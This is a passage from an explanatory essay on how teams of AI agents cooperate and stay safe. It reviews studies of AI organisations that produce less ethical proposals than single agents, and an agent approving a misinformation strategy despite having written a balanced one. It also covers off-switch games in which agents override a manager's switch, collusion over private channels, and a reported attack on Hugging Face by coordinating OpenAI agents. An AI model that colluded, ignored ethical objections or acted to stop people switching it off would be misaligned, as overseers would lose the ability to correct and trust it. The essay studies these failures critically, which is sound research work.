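where ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. In words, the agent should pursue a goal if it wants the result and either a partner wants it too or the agent can manage without help. It can go wrong by pursuing something it doesn't want, by waiting for help that will never come, or by working alone when a partner would have helped it to something better.

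One test used a grid with a target in each corner and one in the centre. A corner gives a reward of 1 to an agent whose goal is that corner, but only if both agents go there. The centre gives 0.2 and needs only one agent. An agent can't move again once it has reached a target. If it believes there is a probability p that its partner has the same goal, its expected reward for going to the corner is p, so the corner is the better choice whenever p is above 0.2. An agent that can't tell what its partner's goal is therefore has good reason to try to cooperate.

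The trained agents did cooperate too much. When the partner shared none of their goals, agents trained with a standard learning method chose the centre less than 30% of the time. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' own method, GRILL, did better, although its agents also went to some corners in vain. GRILL splits the learning in two:

1. From recordings of other agents, it learns how to pursue each kind of goal, such as walking to a fruit and picking it.
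2. By trial and error, it learns which goal to choose with the present partner.

The split makes sense because an agent picks an apple the same way whoever its partner is, but whether it should go for an apple that takes two to pick depends on whether the partner wants it. In a harder test with three kinds of fruit, GRILL's agents pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time. But they had mainly learned to avoid hopeless attempts at cooperation. When the partner did share their goals, they still worked alone too often, slightly more often than agents trained with the other methods.

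The agents could also see a signal of their partner's goal. A second version of GRILL also learned to predict the partner's actions. This raised its average reward by only 5.5% when the signal was clear, but by 95.2% when it was very noisy and by 142.6% when there was none. Observing a partner's actions can therefore partly replace being told its goal. The agents in the migration had such evidence, since a backend that keeps reappearing in Go suggests that somebody was told to use Go.

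These experiments had only two agents, both of which could see the whole grid. They also leave out the problem that caused the fights over the backend, because a partner with different goals didn't help the agent but had no reason to undo its work. Under the formula, migrating the backend to Rust is worth pursuing whatever the other agents want, because one agent can do it alone. But an agent on a shared server also has to consider whether the others will undo the migration.

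## Does a team of safe agents behave safely?

The agents that fought over the backend had incompatible orders, but a team can also do harm when its members share a goal and cooperate. Most safety research examines one model at a time, so it matters whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. They call the teams AI organisations.

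### The same model, alone and in a team

In ten of the tasks, the organisation is a consultancy. A client asks for a proposal on a question such as how a regional bank can raise its profits. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern then email each other, and one of them writes the proposal. The researchers based each request on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. The request about the bank, for example, draws on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid a large settlement over discriminatory lending. An easy way to satisfy the client may therefore be one that regulators consider illegal.

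The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved each other's code. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection where fake news tended to get more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers designed both tasks so that no program could get the best result for both the business and the public.

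Each result received a business score and an ethics score. For software, the scores came from running the programs and counting views, fake articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis. For proposals, a language model gave both scores on a scale from 1 to 7, using ethics questions drawn from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. A low ethics score therefore means that a proposal departed from Anthropic's own standard, and Shen and colleagues don't claim to measure ethics more broadly.

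With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics, on average. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. On a request to expand a social media business, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and organisations averaged 3.41.

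A language model might score cautious wording higher, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the language model. The gap was smaller in people's ratings, mainly because they rated the single agents' proposals lower than the model did. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics or law.

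Some of the gap may come from organisations searching more widely than single agents. On the sepsis task, they tried a greater variety of approaches. When the cheapest policy is also one of the most harmful, a team that explores more is more likely to find it, which is again the problem with a faulty G.

### Lost constraints and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that the organisations did worse on ethics partly because the subtasks left out the ethical constraint. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering them. A single agent saw the whole request and always reasoned about the ethics. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines,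 while 37 of the 50 organisations relied on a language model alone. The ethical constraint was neglected in much the same way as a shared budget that no agent is responsible for.

The other reason was that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In the software teams, reviewers approved work too readily. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

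How often a team refuses a request depends heavily on what it does when one agent objects. Suppose five agents receive a request that each refuses half the time, and they decide independently. If one willing agent is enough to produce a proposal, the team refuses only when all five do, which happens 1 time in 32. If a single refusal stops the work, the same five agents refuse as a team 31 times in 32. Copies of one model wouldn't decide independently, which would bring both figures closer to one half. Even so, a team that needs only one willing agent would refuse less often than a single agent, and a team that stops at any refusal would refuse more often.

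These explanations come from reading transcripts, which is weaker evidence than changing one thing and measuring the result. Shen and colleagues did test some remedies, and report that adding a review was not enough to close the gap. That fits their second explanation, because an extra reviewer can defer to its colleagues as easily as the first did.

The gap did not depend strongly on how the team was organised either. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. They also told some agents to ignore ethics. Consultancies with more agents that had not been told this scored higher on ethics and lower on business.

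### Do better models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the organisations trailed single agents on ethics and led them on business, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
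| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. Single agents scored about the same with both models, so the change was in how the organisations behaved. In the news task, single agents and organisations both improved by 0.213, so the gap stayed the same. But an organisation running Opus 4.5 still scored 0.071 higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent. A company that already trusted a single Opus 4.1 agent with this task would have no reason, on this measure, to reject an organisation running Opus 4.5.

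The organisations' business lead over single agents shrank along with the ethics gap. In the consultancy tasks, the lead fell from 0.550 to 0.062, so a company that switched to Opus 4.5 would have got safer proposals but little benefit from using a team. Much of the older organisations' lead probably came from proposals that single agents would not write.

Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, so a team's score had less room to fall. GPT-5 mini worked better alone because its organisations had trouble following basic instructions, such as sending emails in the right format. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own published rules, single agents and organisations differed in only some scenarios.

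Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that well-behaved agents don't automatically make a well-behaved team. This is well supported as a claim about guarantees, because one model that behaves worse in a team is enough to show that testing agents individually can't establish that the team is safe.

They also argue that an organisation of aligned agents is not itself aligned unless somebody designs its division of work and coordination to preserve the constraints. That goes beyond the evidence, because Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings without such a design. Better training of individual agents can evidently carry over to the team, but nobody could have predicted that it would for sepsis and not for news. A company therefore still has to test the team, even if every agent has passed its own tests. The study doesn't cover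 the newer models used in the backend migration, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

### An agent that waits for permission

A person supervising a team can correct some of its mistakes if the agents allow it. An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it or switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an agent is unsure whether a person would want a certain action. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either approve the action or switch the agent off.

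Suppose a drone is about to spray a field. Spraying is worth 10 if the field is empty and −8 if someone is in it, and the drone assigns each case a probability of 1/2. If it sprays at once, its expected payoff is (10 − 8)/2 = 1. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits for a farmer who can see the field and always decides correctly, it sprays only when the field is empty, so its expected payoff is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The drone has a reason to wait even if its only goal is to maximize this payoff, because the farmer has information it lacks.

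The reason weakens when the farmer makes mistakes. In the usual model, a person approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) ÷ (e^(u/β) + 1),

where β measures how unreliable the person is. When β is close to 0, the person almost always decides correctly, and when β is very large, the decision is close to a coin toss. Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent then does at least as well by waiting exactly when

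|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, but they may also block a useful one. At the threshold, these two effects balance. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Without asking, it acts above that range and switches itself off below it. If σ falls to 0.5, the agent waits only when μ is between −0.125 and 0.125. The agent is therefore less likely to wait when it is surer of what people want or thinks less of their judgement.

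### When waiting depends on the other agent

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are switched off. For a group to be corrigible, two conditions must hold:

1. It is an equilibrium for all the agents to wait.
2. In every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off.

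They illustrate the difference with two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once, wait for its government's approval or switch itself off. In each cell, the first number is system 1's payoff and the second is system 2's.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
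| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When the other system is off, each system gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is individually corrigible. When both are on, both waiting is an equilibrium, because each gets 6 and would not gain by acting. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because each gets 3 and would get only 2 by waiting. This second equilibrium means the group is not corrigible under the definition, even though the best equilibrium is for both to wait.

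How serious this is depends on what each system expects of the other. If system 2 waits with probability p and otherwise acts, system 1 expects 6p + 2(1 − p) from waiting and 4p + 3(1 − p) from acting. Waiting is better whenever p is above 1/3, so a system will wait unless it thinks the other is at least twice as likely to act as to wait. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that cautious developers would assume the worst about a rival, and two systems built on that assumption would both act.

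The countries have rival interests because the system that acts first gains an advantage over the other, so the example is more like a conflict between principals than a problem within a team. Agrawal and colleagues say the table is an illustration and does not directly fit their formal model.

### When all the agents want the same thing

In the formal model, both agents and the person overseeing them receive the same payoff, so nobody gains at another's expense. The agents may still disagree about what that payoff will be. Let u₁ be the payoff if only agent 1 acts, u₂ the payoff if only agent 2 acts, and f(u₁, u₂) the payoff if both act.

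If the values add up, so that f = u₁ + u₂, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is individually corrigible. This holds for any number of agents and for beliefs of any shape. For example, if two drones spray separate fields, whether drone 1 should ask about its field doesn't depend on what drone 2 does.

If the values don't add up, the result depends on what each agent believes its action would add to the other's:

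z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

This has the same form as the difference reward. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when agent 2 acts, agent 1 still prefers to wait if and only if its belief about z passes the single-agent test. Suppose σ and β are 1, agent 1 values its own action at 0.4, and acting together is worth an extra 0.15. Alone, agent 1 waits because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If agent 2 is going to act, agent 1 acts too, because 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 is above the threshold.

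The published version by Agrawal and colleagues replaces the cable example with one that fits the model. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same company, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. An agent that acts launches its campaign despite the manager's off switch. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget 40/60, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent estimates the value of its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, and σ and β are again 1.

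1. If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The same is true the other way round, so both agents are individually corrigible.
2. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from acting, so it acts.
3. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too.

Both agents act in the only equilibrium where each makes a definite choice. Agent 1 then expects −0.10 and agent 2 expects 0.10, although they would expect 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited. Each acts to keep the manager from running only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money.

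This depends on a disagreement that may be easy to resolve. In the model, the agents know each other's estimates, but neither changes its own. If agent 2 adopted agent 1's estimates, it would scrap its campaign, and agent 1 would then wait for the manager's decision. No agent would override the manager, although the group would still be incorrigible under the definition because agent 2 didn't ask before scrapping its campaign. The model doesn't allow agents to compare their evidence before they decide, but agents that serve the same manager could do so.

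The problem also depends on the manager's mistakes. A manager who always picked the most profitable option would never leave an agent worse off for waiting, whatever the other agent did. Giving a team's supervisor better information can therefore make the team more corrigible without any change to the agents.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a slight departure from it can break the result, but a slight departure affects few agents. With the extra 0.15, an individually corrigible agent whose partner acts stops waiting only if it estimates the value of its own action at more than 0.35. It would therefore still help to divide the work so that the agents' contributions are nearly additive, which Agrawal and colleagues suggest as one remedy.

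These results show what agents would do if they calculated expected payoffs correctly. None of them comes from an experiment with real agents, and a language model may wait or act for different reasons.

### Can a group take up a goal that nobody assigned?

The agents discussed so far pursued goals that people gave them, but a group might also settle on a position because its members copy each other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" to "pizza" against "pasta".

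In a typical run, 50 copies of a model each started with one of the two opinions. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported, and prompted it to choose one. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

Write m for the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. The probability that an agent picked the first opinion closely followed

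P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[k(m + h)]),

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, k measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for the first opinion.

Suppose k is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 45 of the 50 agents support the second opinion, the next agent picks the first only about 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who support it, so the group stays with an opinion it would not have chosen from an even start. If the preference is stronger, such as h = 0.4, the next agent picks the first opinion 17% of the time with the same 45-to-5 split, and the group gradually shifts to it.

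A group can get stuck in this way if k is above 1 and h is small enough. For k = 2, the limit on h is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side they did not prefer. For most groups, the formula correctly predicted whether they would stay there or recover.

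Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect on such a group. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues had a group of 50 Gemma agents choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", and added 35 stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. When the question was about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. In some other cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion permanently.

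De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opinion it would not have reached from an even start. This definition is broad enough to include harmless preferences, such as one for pasta. The agents saw only the opinion labels and the number of supporters, and the researchers switched off or minimised extended reasoning for most of the models. An agent that has a task, a memory and a reason to object might be harder to sway. The study shows how a group can hold on to a position once most of its members have it, but not that a group would act on a goal it picked up in this way.

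### When part of a team works for itself

A smaller group inside a team might also start to serve itself. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this on tasks where agents have to coordinate, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents discuss who should do what, then each makes its choices. The researchers know how much every combination of choices is worth, so they can calculate how much better each agent could have done, which they call the agent's regret.

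In the main test, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to favour themselves or hide anything. The researchers looked for signs of collusion in the agents' messages and actions. A language model scored how collusive the conversation was, from 0 to 5. For actions, the researchers measured whether the pair had an advantage, meaning less regret on average than the rest of the team.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the conversation score by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the researchers could not tell whether the channel affected what the agents did. The pair gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models, but if the channel made no difference, chance alone would produce 11 or more about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues did find an advantage in a longer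 test with GPT-4.1 mini, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

Even the rise in the conversation score may reflect ordinary cooperation. In one private message, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which would also be sensible on a public channel. Under one of the scoring guides, mild coordination that could be normal earns 2 points, so an average rise of half a point doesn't require any agent to have plotted against the team. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

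The results were clearer when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The pair gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models. But some colluding agents planned to favour themselves and then chose actions that did not. With Kimi K2, colluding agents did no better when they were allowed to choose first, which suggests that they had better options and failed to take them.

An agent's position in the team also mattered. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared supplies. Colluding groups that included it usually achieved their aims, but groups of departments alone often couldn't because they had fewer ways to affect the others. A company with limited time for monitoring should therefore pay most attention to agents that control what the rest of the team needs.

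### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were supposed to work separately but communicated with each other. Nakamura and colleagues describe the incident as a case of agents that coordinate through message boards and may pursue an objective other than the one they were given.

How much the group influenced each agent is uncertain. Even the agent that cited its peers' participation might have continued without them. Copies of the same model in the same situation can arrive at the same idea independently, so many agents joining doesn't show that they persuaded each other. The messages may also have given agents information they needed for something they were already willing to do. If the agents did defer to their peers, their training may have taught them to, as OpenAI believes. Researchers could help separate these explanations by running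 the same agents in a closed simulation, some alone, some with peers that take part and some with peers that refuse.

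## How is a team kept on its goal once work has begun?

Team members with compatible goals can still stop working together once work has begun, because they learn different things at different times. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and the rules of the road, but nobody would call them a team. When drivers decide to travel as a convoy, the group acts more like a single agent with its own goal.

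A convoy can fail even when each driver intends to do their part and knows that the others do too. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of driver A leading the way until driver B recognises the road home. If A realises that A doesn't know where B lives, A has to give up the plan, and nothing stops A from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The convoy can also break up without either driver giving up the plan. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

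### The duty to tell the others

Levesque and colleagues' answer became known as joint intention theory. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal p when

1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true,
2. they mutually believe that both want it to become true,
3. until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted, they mutually believe that each holds p at least as a weak goal.

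Agents mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. An agent holds p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately discovered that p is achieved or impossible and now wants to make this mutually believed.

Suppose the drones' map is useful only if it covers all 100 hectares, and at 10:10 fog settles on strip 1 for the day. Drone 1 knows that the team can't finish. If it has no duty to tell the others, it flies home and leaves them to spend half an hour on a map that nobody can use. If drone 2 sees drone 1 leave, it can't tell whether drone 1 has finished, broken down or given up. In a case where the team could still finish, drone 2 might wrongly give up too. If drone 1 does have a duty to tell the others, it replaces its old goal with the goal of making sure that they know about the fog.

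The others can then keep working until they hear from drone 1, even if they lose sight of it. Levesque and colleagues prove that each member of a joint commitment stays individually committed until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, so suspecting that a teammate has given up is not a sufficient reason to stop.

The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief, but over an unreliable radio they can't. After drone 1 reports the fog, it doesn't know whether drone 2 heard. If drone 2 confirms, it doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and every further confirmation raises the same doubt. Levesque and colleagues mention that agents can avoid this problem by agreeing on an expiry date. The 10:40 return time in the drone assignment works like this, because it ends the task without any message.

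### Helping with each other's parts

Two cooks can be jointly committed to making dinner and still both make lasagne. Under the SharedPlans theory in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996), a group must also agree on at least part of a recipe, meaning the set of actions that will produce the result. Each member must intend that the group succeed and that the others succeed in their parts. Each part then needs a member or subgroup with a plan for it.

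In their example, Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't have to know how Dan makes his lasagne, but they can't both use the same pan at once. They can also start with incomplete plans. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe.

Now suppose Kate notices that the oven runs hot. Dinner is still possible, so the duty in joint intention theory doesn't yet apply. But Kate intends that Dan's lasagne succeed, which gives her a reason to warn him.

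### Nine failures in a helicopter company

Tambe built these ideas into working systems, described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). His agents piloted helicopters in a military training simulator. At first their programmers wrote a separate coordination rule for each situation, such as one that made a scout report to the helicopters waiting behind it. These rules worked well enough for two or three pilots, but as the teams and missions grew, exercises in 1995 and 1996 produced failures that nobody had anticipated. Tambe lists nine, including those in the table. He replaced the situation-specific rules with about 300 general ones, which he called STEAM.

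| What went wrong | What STEAM changed |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, abandoning the company | An agent can end a team activity only by informing the team |
| One pilot processed its orders first and left while the others were still at base | The leader announces the activity, and nobody starts until every member has confirmed |
| The only scout crashed, and the company waited indefinitely for its report | The agents know which roles an activity needs and notice when one is lost |
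| The orders assigned no scout, and the company waited indefinitely | Another group can volunteer for the missing role |
| Everyone ran out of ammunition, but the company did not infer that its mission was over | An activity that needs at least one able member ends when none is left |
| Two companies shared a radio channel, and a commander's first message got lost | The leader repeats a message if the replies don't arrive in time |

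STEAM relies mainly on joint intentions because they directly specify when an agent should report. With SharedPlans, an agent first has to work out why its teammates need the information. Tambe still borrowed from SharedPlans the idea that a message should include the information needed for the next step. A pilot that spots a tank therefore reports the tank's position as well as the need to change course, so that the others can avoid it.

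When an essential role is left unfilled, the agents look for a substitute that has the right abilities and isn't already doing something equally essential. If they find none, the whole team gives up its goal and returns home.

### Is a message worth its cost?

Messages take time, and in hostile surroundings they can put a team at risk. A STEAM agent therefore reports the end of an activity only if

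τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, C_mt is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 1 and there is a 10% chance that the other drones have missed something. If missing it would cost 50, the expected loss is 5 and the drone should report it. If missing it would cost 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and the drone should stay silent. In good visibility, Tambe's pilots did not announce that they had reached points on their route, but they did announce enemy tanks. They worked with rough values (low, medium or high) because nobody had exact ones.

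Tambe compared a team that used this rule with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless one that hardly ever did. He ran four helicopters under six conditions, which varied factors such as visibility and the penalties for sending messages. The team with the rule and the cautious team both completed the mission in all six, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. In a separate transport mission, a reckless team managed with only one or two messages until Tambe made some of the helicopters arrive late.

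STEAM dealt with all nine original failures, but this is weak evidence for the system because Tambe built it in response to them. The transport missions are better evidence, because the agents reused the same rules there with no new ones for coordination. In simulated football, however, the players could use only 38% of the rules. This was partly because they often failed to recognise when a teammate had missed a pass, and a duty to report a problem helps only if some member notices it.

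### What language-model teams have kept

Dignum and Dignum argue that current language-model agents make little use of this older research. In their comparison, the agents lack explicit intentions, ways to negotiate and records of which other agents they can trust. The agents exchange messages but coordinate only shallowly, because they have no shared model of their goals, resources and dependencies.

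Suppose one agent books a traveller's flight and another books the hotel. If no flight is available on the last day, the traveller has to stay an extra night, so the hotel agent must learn of the change. The hotel may be full, and the traveller may then have to approve a different one. Messages in ordinary language can also cause confusion. For example, if you want to avoid a visitor, your agent might ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. You want the host's agent to check what it already knows, not to ask the visitor on your behalf. Older agent languages had different message types for these two requests.

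Dignum and Dignum's criticism is too broad for some systems. Many teams have an orchestrator, which does part of what STEAM's leader did, and the agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws had a shared forum. An enforced commitment to the team seems to be missing more often. A STEAM agent could not end a team activity without updating the team's shared record, but a language model may report a dead end or stop without telling the team, depending on its instructions and training.

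It is unclear how much harm this does. In Cemri and colleagues' records, agents rarely withheld information but often didn't know when to stop. A duty to tell the others can't help agents stop if none of them has realised that the task is over.

### Measuring how far an agent has strayed

A team can also check its members' work against their assignments instead of relying on them to report problems. In *SEPM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a manager agent compares each agent's goal, plan and understanding of the situation with a shared record of who does what and which steps depend on which.

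The score for goals combines two comparisons:

D_g = 0.55 × (1 − text similarity) + 0.45 × (1 − judge's score).

A program calculates how similar the wording of the agent's goal is to that of its assigned goal. A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well what the agent intends to do fits its assignment and the team's task. The manager steps in if D_g is above 0.35.

The score for plans is

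D_p = (steps with different actions + links found in only one plan) ÷ (all steps + all links),

where a link means that one step must come before another. The manager steps in above 0.40. There is no score for the situation. Any contradiction between sufficiently reliable reports about a relevant fact is enough.

In Liu and colleagues' household example, agent A has to clean cups, B has to clean dishes, and C has to inspect a cabinet and put everything away. When B starts to put an apple in the refrigerator, the manager sends B back to the dishes. C then asks for a cup that A has located but not yet confirmed as clean. The manager makes C wait for evidence that the cup is clean, but C can inspect the cabinet in the meantime.

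Comparing texts is a poor way to judge goals. "Find a restaurant for Friday" and "book a restaurant for Friday" have nearly the same wording, but only the second commits the user to anything. Liu and colleagues use this difference between finding and booking to explain why they added the judge. Even so, high text similarity can outweigh a low score from the judge. If the similarity is 0.9 and the judge's score is 0.4, D_g is 0.055 + 0.27 = 0.325, so the manager does nothing. Conversely, if a harmless rewording lowers the similarity below about 0.36, the manager steps in even if the judge gives a perfect score.

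The formula for plans counts every step equally. If an agent's plan has ten steps in a row, joined by nine links, and the agent changes "archive the old files" to "delete the old files", D_p is only 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.05, far below the threshold. To enforce limits this important, a team still needs a hard check on the action itself. These comparisons also would not reveal a mistake in the assignment.

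Liu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, websites and office work. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| | Household | Websites | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without additions | 59.7 | 12.4 | 41.7 |
| With the shared record and a memory of earlier tasks | 86.6 | 34.0 | 45.3 |
| With correction of departures as well | 89.6 | 38.3 | 54.7 |

Most of the improvement on household tasks and websites came from the shared record and the memory. Correcting departures then added 3 points on household tasks. That is 4 tasks out of 134, and it could be chance because each condition ran only once. The 9-point gain on office work is harder to attribute to chance. When Liu and colleagues replaced the explicit links between steps with written descriptions, scores fell by 8 to 17 points. These results measure how well the teams did their tasks, but not how many departures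 the formulas caught or how many false alarms they raised.

### Who may change the goal?

Sometimes an agent's goal differs from its assignment because somebody has changed the goal, so the team has to know who is allowed to make changes. The person in charge can change the team goal, but only within the limits of their role. Dignum and Dignum point out that a boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the boss's home. Similarly, a farmer can cancel the map but can't exempt the drones from aviation law. Every agent also has to be told about the change. If the farmer tells only drone 4 that the map is no longer needed, the other drones will keep working on it.

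An orchestrator should be free to divide the work again when circumstances change, but it should not replace the team goal or loosen the limits it was given, just as it can't hand out a larger budget than its own. In STEAM, the leader chose the next activity and members followed even if they disagreed. This settled disputes quickly, but it also meant that the whole team followed the leader's mistakes. Tambe left negotiation between members for later research.

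An agent can give its teammates facts that change what the team should do, but that doesn't entitle it to give them orders. In STEAM, any pilot could end the company's flight plan by reporting a tank. This is useful if all the pilots are reliable, but a single mistaken or hijacked agent could stop the whole team. Liu and colleagues' system gives the most weight to the official state of the environment, followed by observations made with tools, verified files and finally an agent's own inferences, which can't establish a fact about the outside world on their own. By the same reasoning, if drone 3 claims that the farmer has cancelled the map, the others should check with the farmer.

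Anthropic and OpenAI take a similar approach in the rules they publish for their models. Under the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, another AI agent can have the role of an operator (a business that deploys Claude) or a user. An orchestrator's instructions therefore carry that role's authority for its subagents, but what the subagents send back counts only as information, as do instructions from agents outside this chain. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved.

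The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by the kind of message that contains them. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a message with authority grants it. If the software connecting the agents delivers one agent's suggestion to another as a user message, the receiving model may mistake the suggestion for an order.

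These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that the models don't always behave that way.

### When to stop and ask

Dignum and Dignum argue that an agent that can't find an appropriate action should ask its user, because a bad action can be worse than none. Once other agents have built on a bad action, somebody has to work out which of their actions to undo. A mistake therefore becomes harder to fix the longer it goes undiscovered.

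An agent can adapt Tambe's rule for messages to decide when to ask a question. It should ask if the probability that it is about to make a mistake, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, is greater than the cost of waiting. Suppose the hotel agent has to pay €200 for a non-refundable extra night, and there is a 25% chance that the traveller would prefer another flight. The expected loss is €50, so if waiting an hour for an answer would cost about €20, the agent should ask. If it can cancel the room for free, it should book the room and tell the traveller.

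Waiting for a person's answer becomes a bigger problem when many agents ask the same person. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, Assaad warns that people decide more slowly than machines, and that their delays can make the machines miss deadlines. She expects the problem to grow with the number of machines, and notes that even a delay of a few minutes can disrupt an operation. Suppose each of 20 agents asks one operator a question every ten minutes, and each answer takes two minutes. The operator would then receive 40 minutes of work every ten minutes. Even without breaks, the operator could keep up with at most five such agents.

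Rushed answers would defeat the purpose of asking, so the team has to ask fewer questions or spend less time waiting for each answer. An orchestrator can answer routine questions about the division of work and pass on only those that affect the goal or its limits. An agent can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, as agent C did with the cabinet. Claude's constitution similarly recommends that, on long tasks, Claude look for ways to ask without stopping and prefer choices that people can reverse, but it says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

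None of this helps when a decision is due within seconds. People then have to set a rule in advance, as ICAO did after Überlingen when it gave TCAS precedence over the controller. Under such a rule, however, the controller may not have time to correct a wrong TCAS instruction.
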